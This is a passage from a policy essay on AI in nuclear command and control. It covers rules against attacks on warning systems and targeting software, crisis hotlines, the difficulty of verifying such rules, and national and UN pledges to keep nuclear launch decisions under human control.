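CSIS suggests that broader rules, covering attacks on the decision and processing layers of a nuclear rival's battle network, may prove more valuable than limits on the number of weapons. These rules would protect the hubs whose loss is most likely to blind a state, but they would also protect the software that guides B's missiles to A's ships. A state that expects to win by disrupting its enemy's network would give up its main advantage. The rules would also forbid the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend against AI projects, at least where a project shares a data centre with the military.

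States seem more likely to support a narrower version, which would protect the functions that detect missile launches and connect leaders with their nuclear forces but leave ordinary targeting software open to attack. But an attacker would again struggle to tell one program from another inside the same building. Wehsener and colleagues' list of possible measures includes keeping certain AI systems out of contested areas, which could help indirectly. If B agreed not to use its fastest targeting software around the island, A would have less reason to attack B's data centre.

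### Hotlines that survive an attack

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 was a teleprinter link. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a Finnish farmer once cut it with a plough. In the 1970s, satellites began carrying most of the messages, which made the hotline less vulnerable to cable damage but would be a weakness in a war that began with attacks on satellites.

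In the island war, A could use a hotline to tell B that it had disabled a data centre by conventional means and had not touched B's warning radars. If a radar went silent, B could ask about it before drawing conclusions, much as the 1971 agreement requires. Written messages are better than speech because translators have more time and an impostor can't use a fake voice. Both sides would still need codes to prove who sent each message.

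Wehsener and colleagues propose more reliable and secure crisis links. Their institute has also promoted CATALINK, a proposed simple messaging system that several nuclear powers could share, which would try other routes when the usual ones fail. It would cost very little by military standards. The political drawback is that A would have to leave this channel open while attacking B's other communications, and B might use it to stall or deceive.

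Leaders may also refuse to use a working line. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Leaders who do talk may not believe each other, especially if an honest explanation would reveal how A got into B's network. The line is probably most useful for accidents, because a government that has hit the wrong building usually wants the other side to know it was a mistake.

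### Could anyone check?

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to confirm that A has no hackers in B's network or that B's launch system requires human approval.

A ban on attacking warning systems is the easiest of these rules to monitor, because the victim notices when a radar stops working, but it is hard to tell a violation from a fault. Suppose B's warning systems have 20 unexplained interruptions a year from ordinary faults, and A secretly causes one more. If B's investigators identify a real intrusion 80 per cent of the time and wrongly blame A for 5 per cent of ordinary faults, they will make on average 0.8 correct accusations and one false one each year, so more than half of their accusations will be wrong.

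States therefore need a forum where they can argue about evidence before they act on it. New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for this, and CFR's list of priorities includes a similar body. It would help in peacetime, but a commission that takes weeks to consider a complaint could do little during a war about a radar that failed minutes earlier.

For software, participants in Wehsener and colleagues' project suggested zero-knowledge reviews, which use cryptography to prove a statement about a program without revealing the program. B might prove that its code contains no path from a sensor reading to a launch order without a human action in between. But the proof would apply only to the code B submitted. A would need further evidence that B runs the same code in the bunker and can't replace it during a crisis.

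The participants also proposed tracking computing power by licensing private firms and checking where processors go. Wehsener and colleagues consider computing power the easiest AI-related technology to verify. They are wary of comparisons with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections in some member states depend on those states offering to be inspected. Chip tracking might reveal a huge new data centre, but it would be almost useless against a dead hand. Perimeter worked with 1980s electronics, and a program that checks four conditions needs hardly any computing power.

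As long as its warning satellites are working, B can observe for itself whether A spares them, so B may not need inspectors to verify the behaviour that matters most to it. A has no comparable way to observe that B has not delegated launch authority.

### Pledges of human control

The rule with the most official support is that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made pledges to this effect in 2022, which also cover the steps that inform a decision. The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 is narrower. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for an agreement like it, called it "a valuable first step".

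Congress included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 goes further because it is a prohibition.

Countries are more divided than these statements suggest. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) likewise found that every nuclear weapons state either abstained or opposed the text.

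France, Britain and the United States were among those that voted against the UN General Assembly resolution, even though it took note of the French and British pledge and the American statement with China, and urged others to make similar declarations. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies on how they would keep AI under human control and, if national security allowed, to inform other countries voluntarily. The three may have objected more to its repeated calls for the total elimination of nuclear weapons than to its demand for human control.

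The United States was also turning against international rules on military AI in general. It voted against a broader resolution on the subject in 2025 after supporting a similar one the year before, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). American diplomats said the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology".

By late 2026, the principle of human control had many supporters but no agreed means of enforcement. On 4 December, the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

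| Commitment | Launch without a human decision | Launch authority given to officers in advance | Attacks on a rival's warning or algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledges, 2022 | Ruled out | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Ruled out | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| UN resolution, 2025 (not binding) | Ruled out | Not addressed | Not addressed |
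| New START, until February 2026 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Interference with treaty monitoring barred |
| US–Soviet agreement of 1971 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Notification of interference required |

Two states could keep the strictest of the human-control pledges, with people making every decision, and still escalate to a launch. Suppose that A and B have both made this pledge. A's officers personally approve an attack on B's data centre, which also turns out to process missile alerts. B's leaders meet, discuss the blank screens and authorise three generals to launch if they lose contact with the capital. A then jams B's communications, again on a human order, and one of the generals decides to fire.

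The pledges are still worth having because they make it harder for a government to justify a fully automatic system and would have ruled out the rejected Soviet design with a time limit. But one country's promise to involve humans in informing a decision does not oblige its rivals to leave those humans with any information.

The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. States could apply the same idea to the software that chooses conventional targets. A's planning system might be set not to recommend an attack on any site that its database links to nuclear warning unless a named official overrides the restriction. A could install this without B's agreement, but it would work only if the database were accurate.
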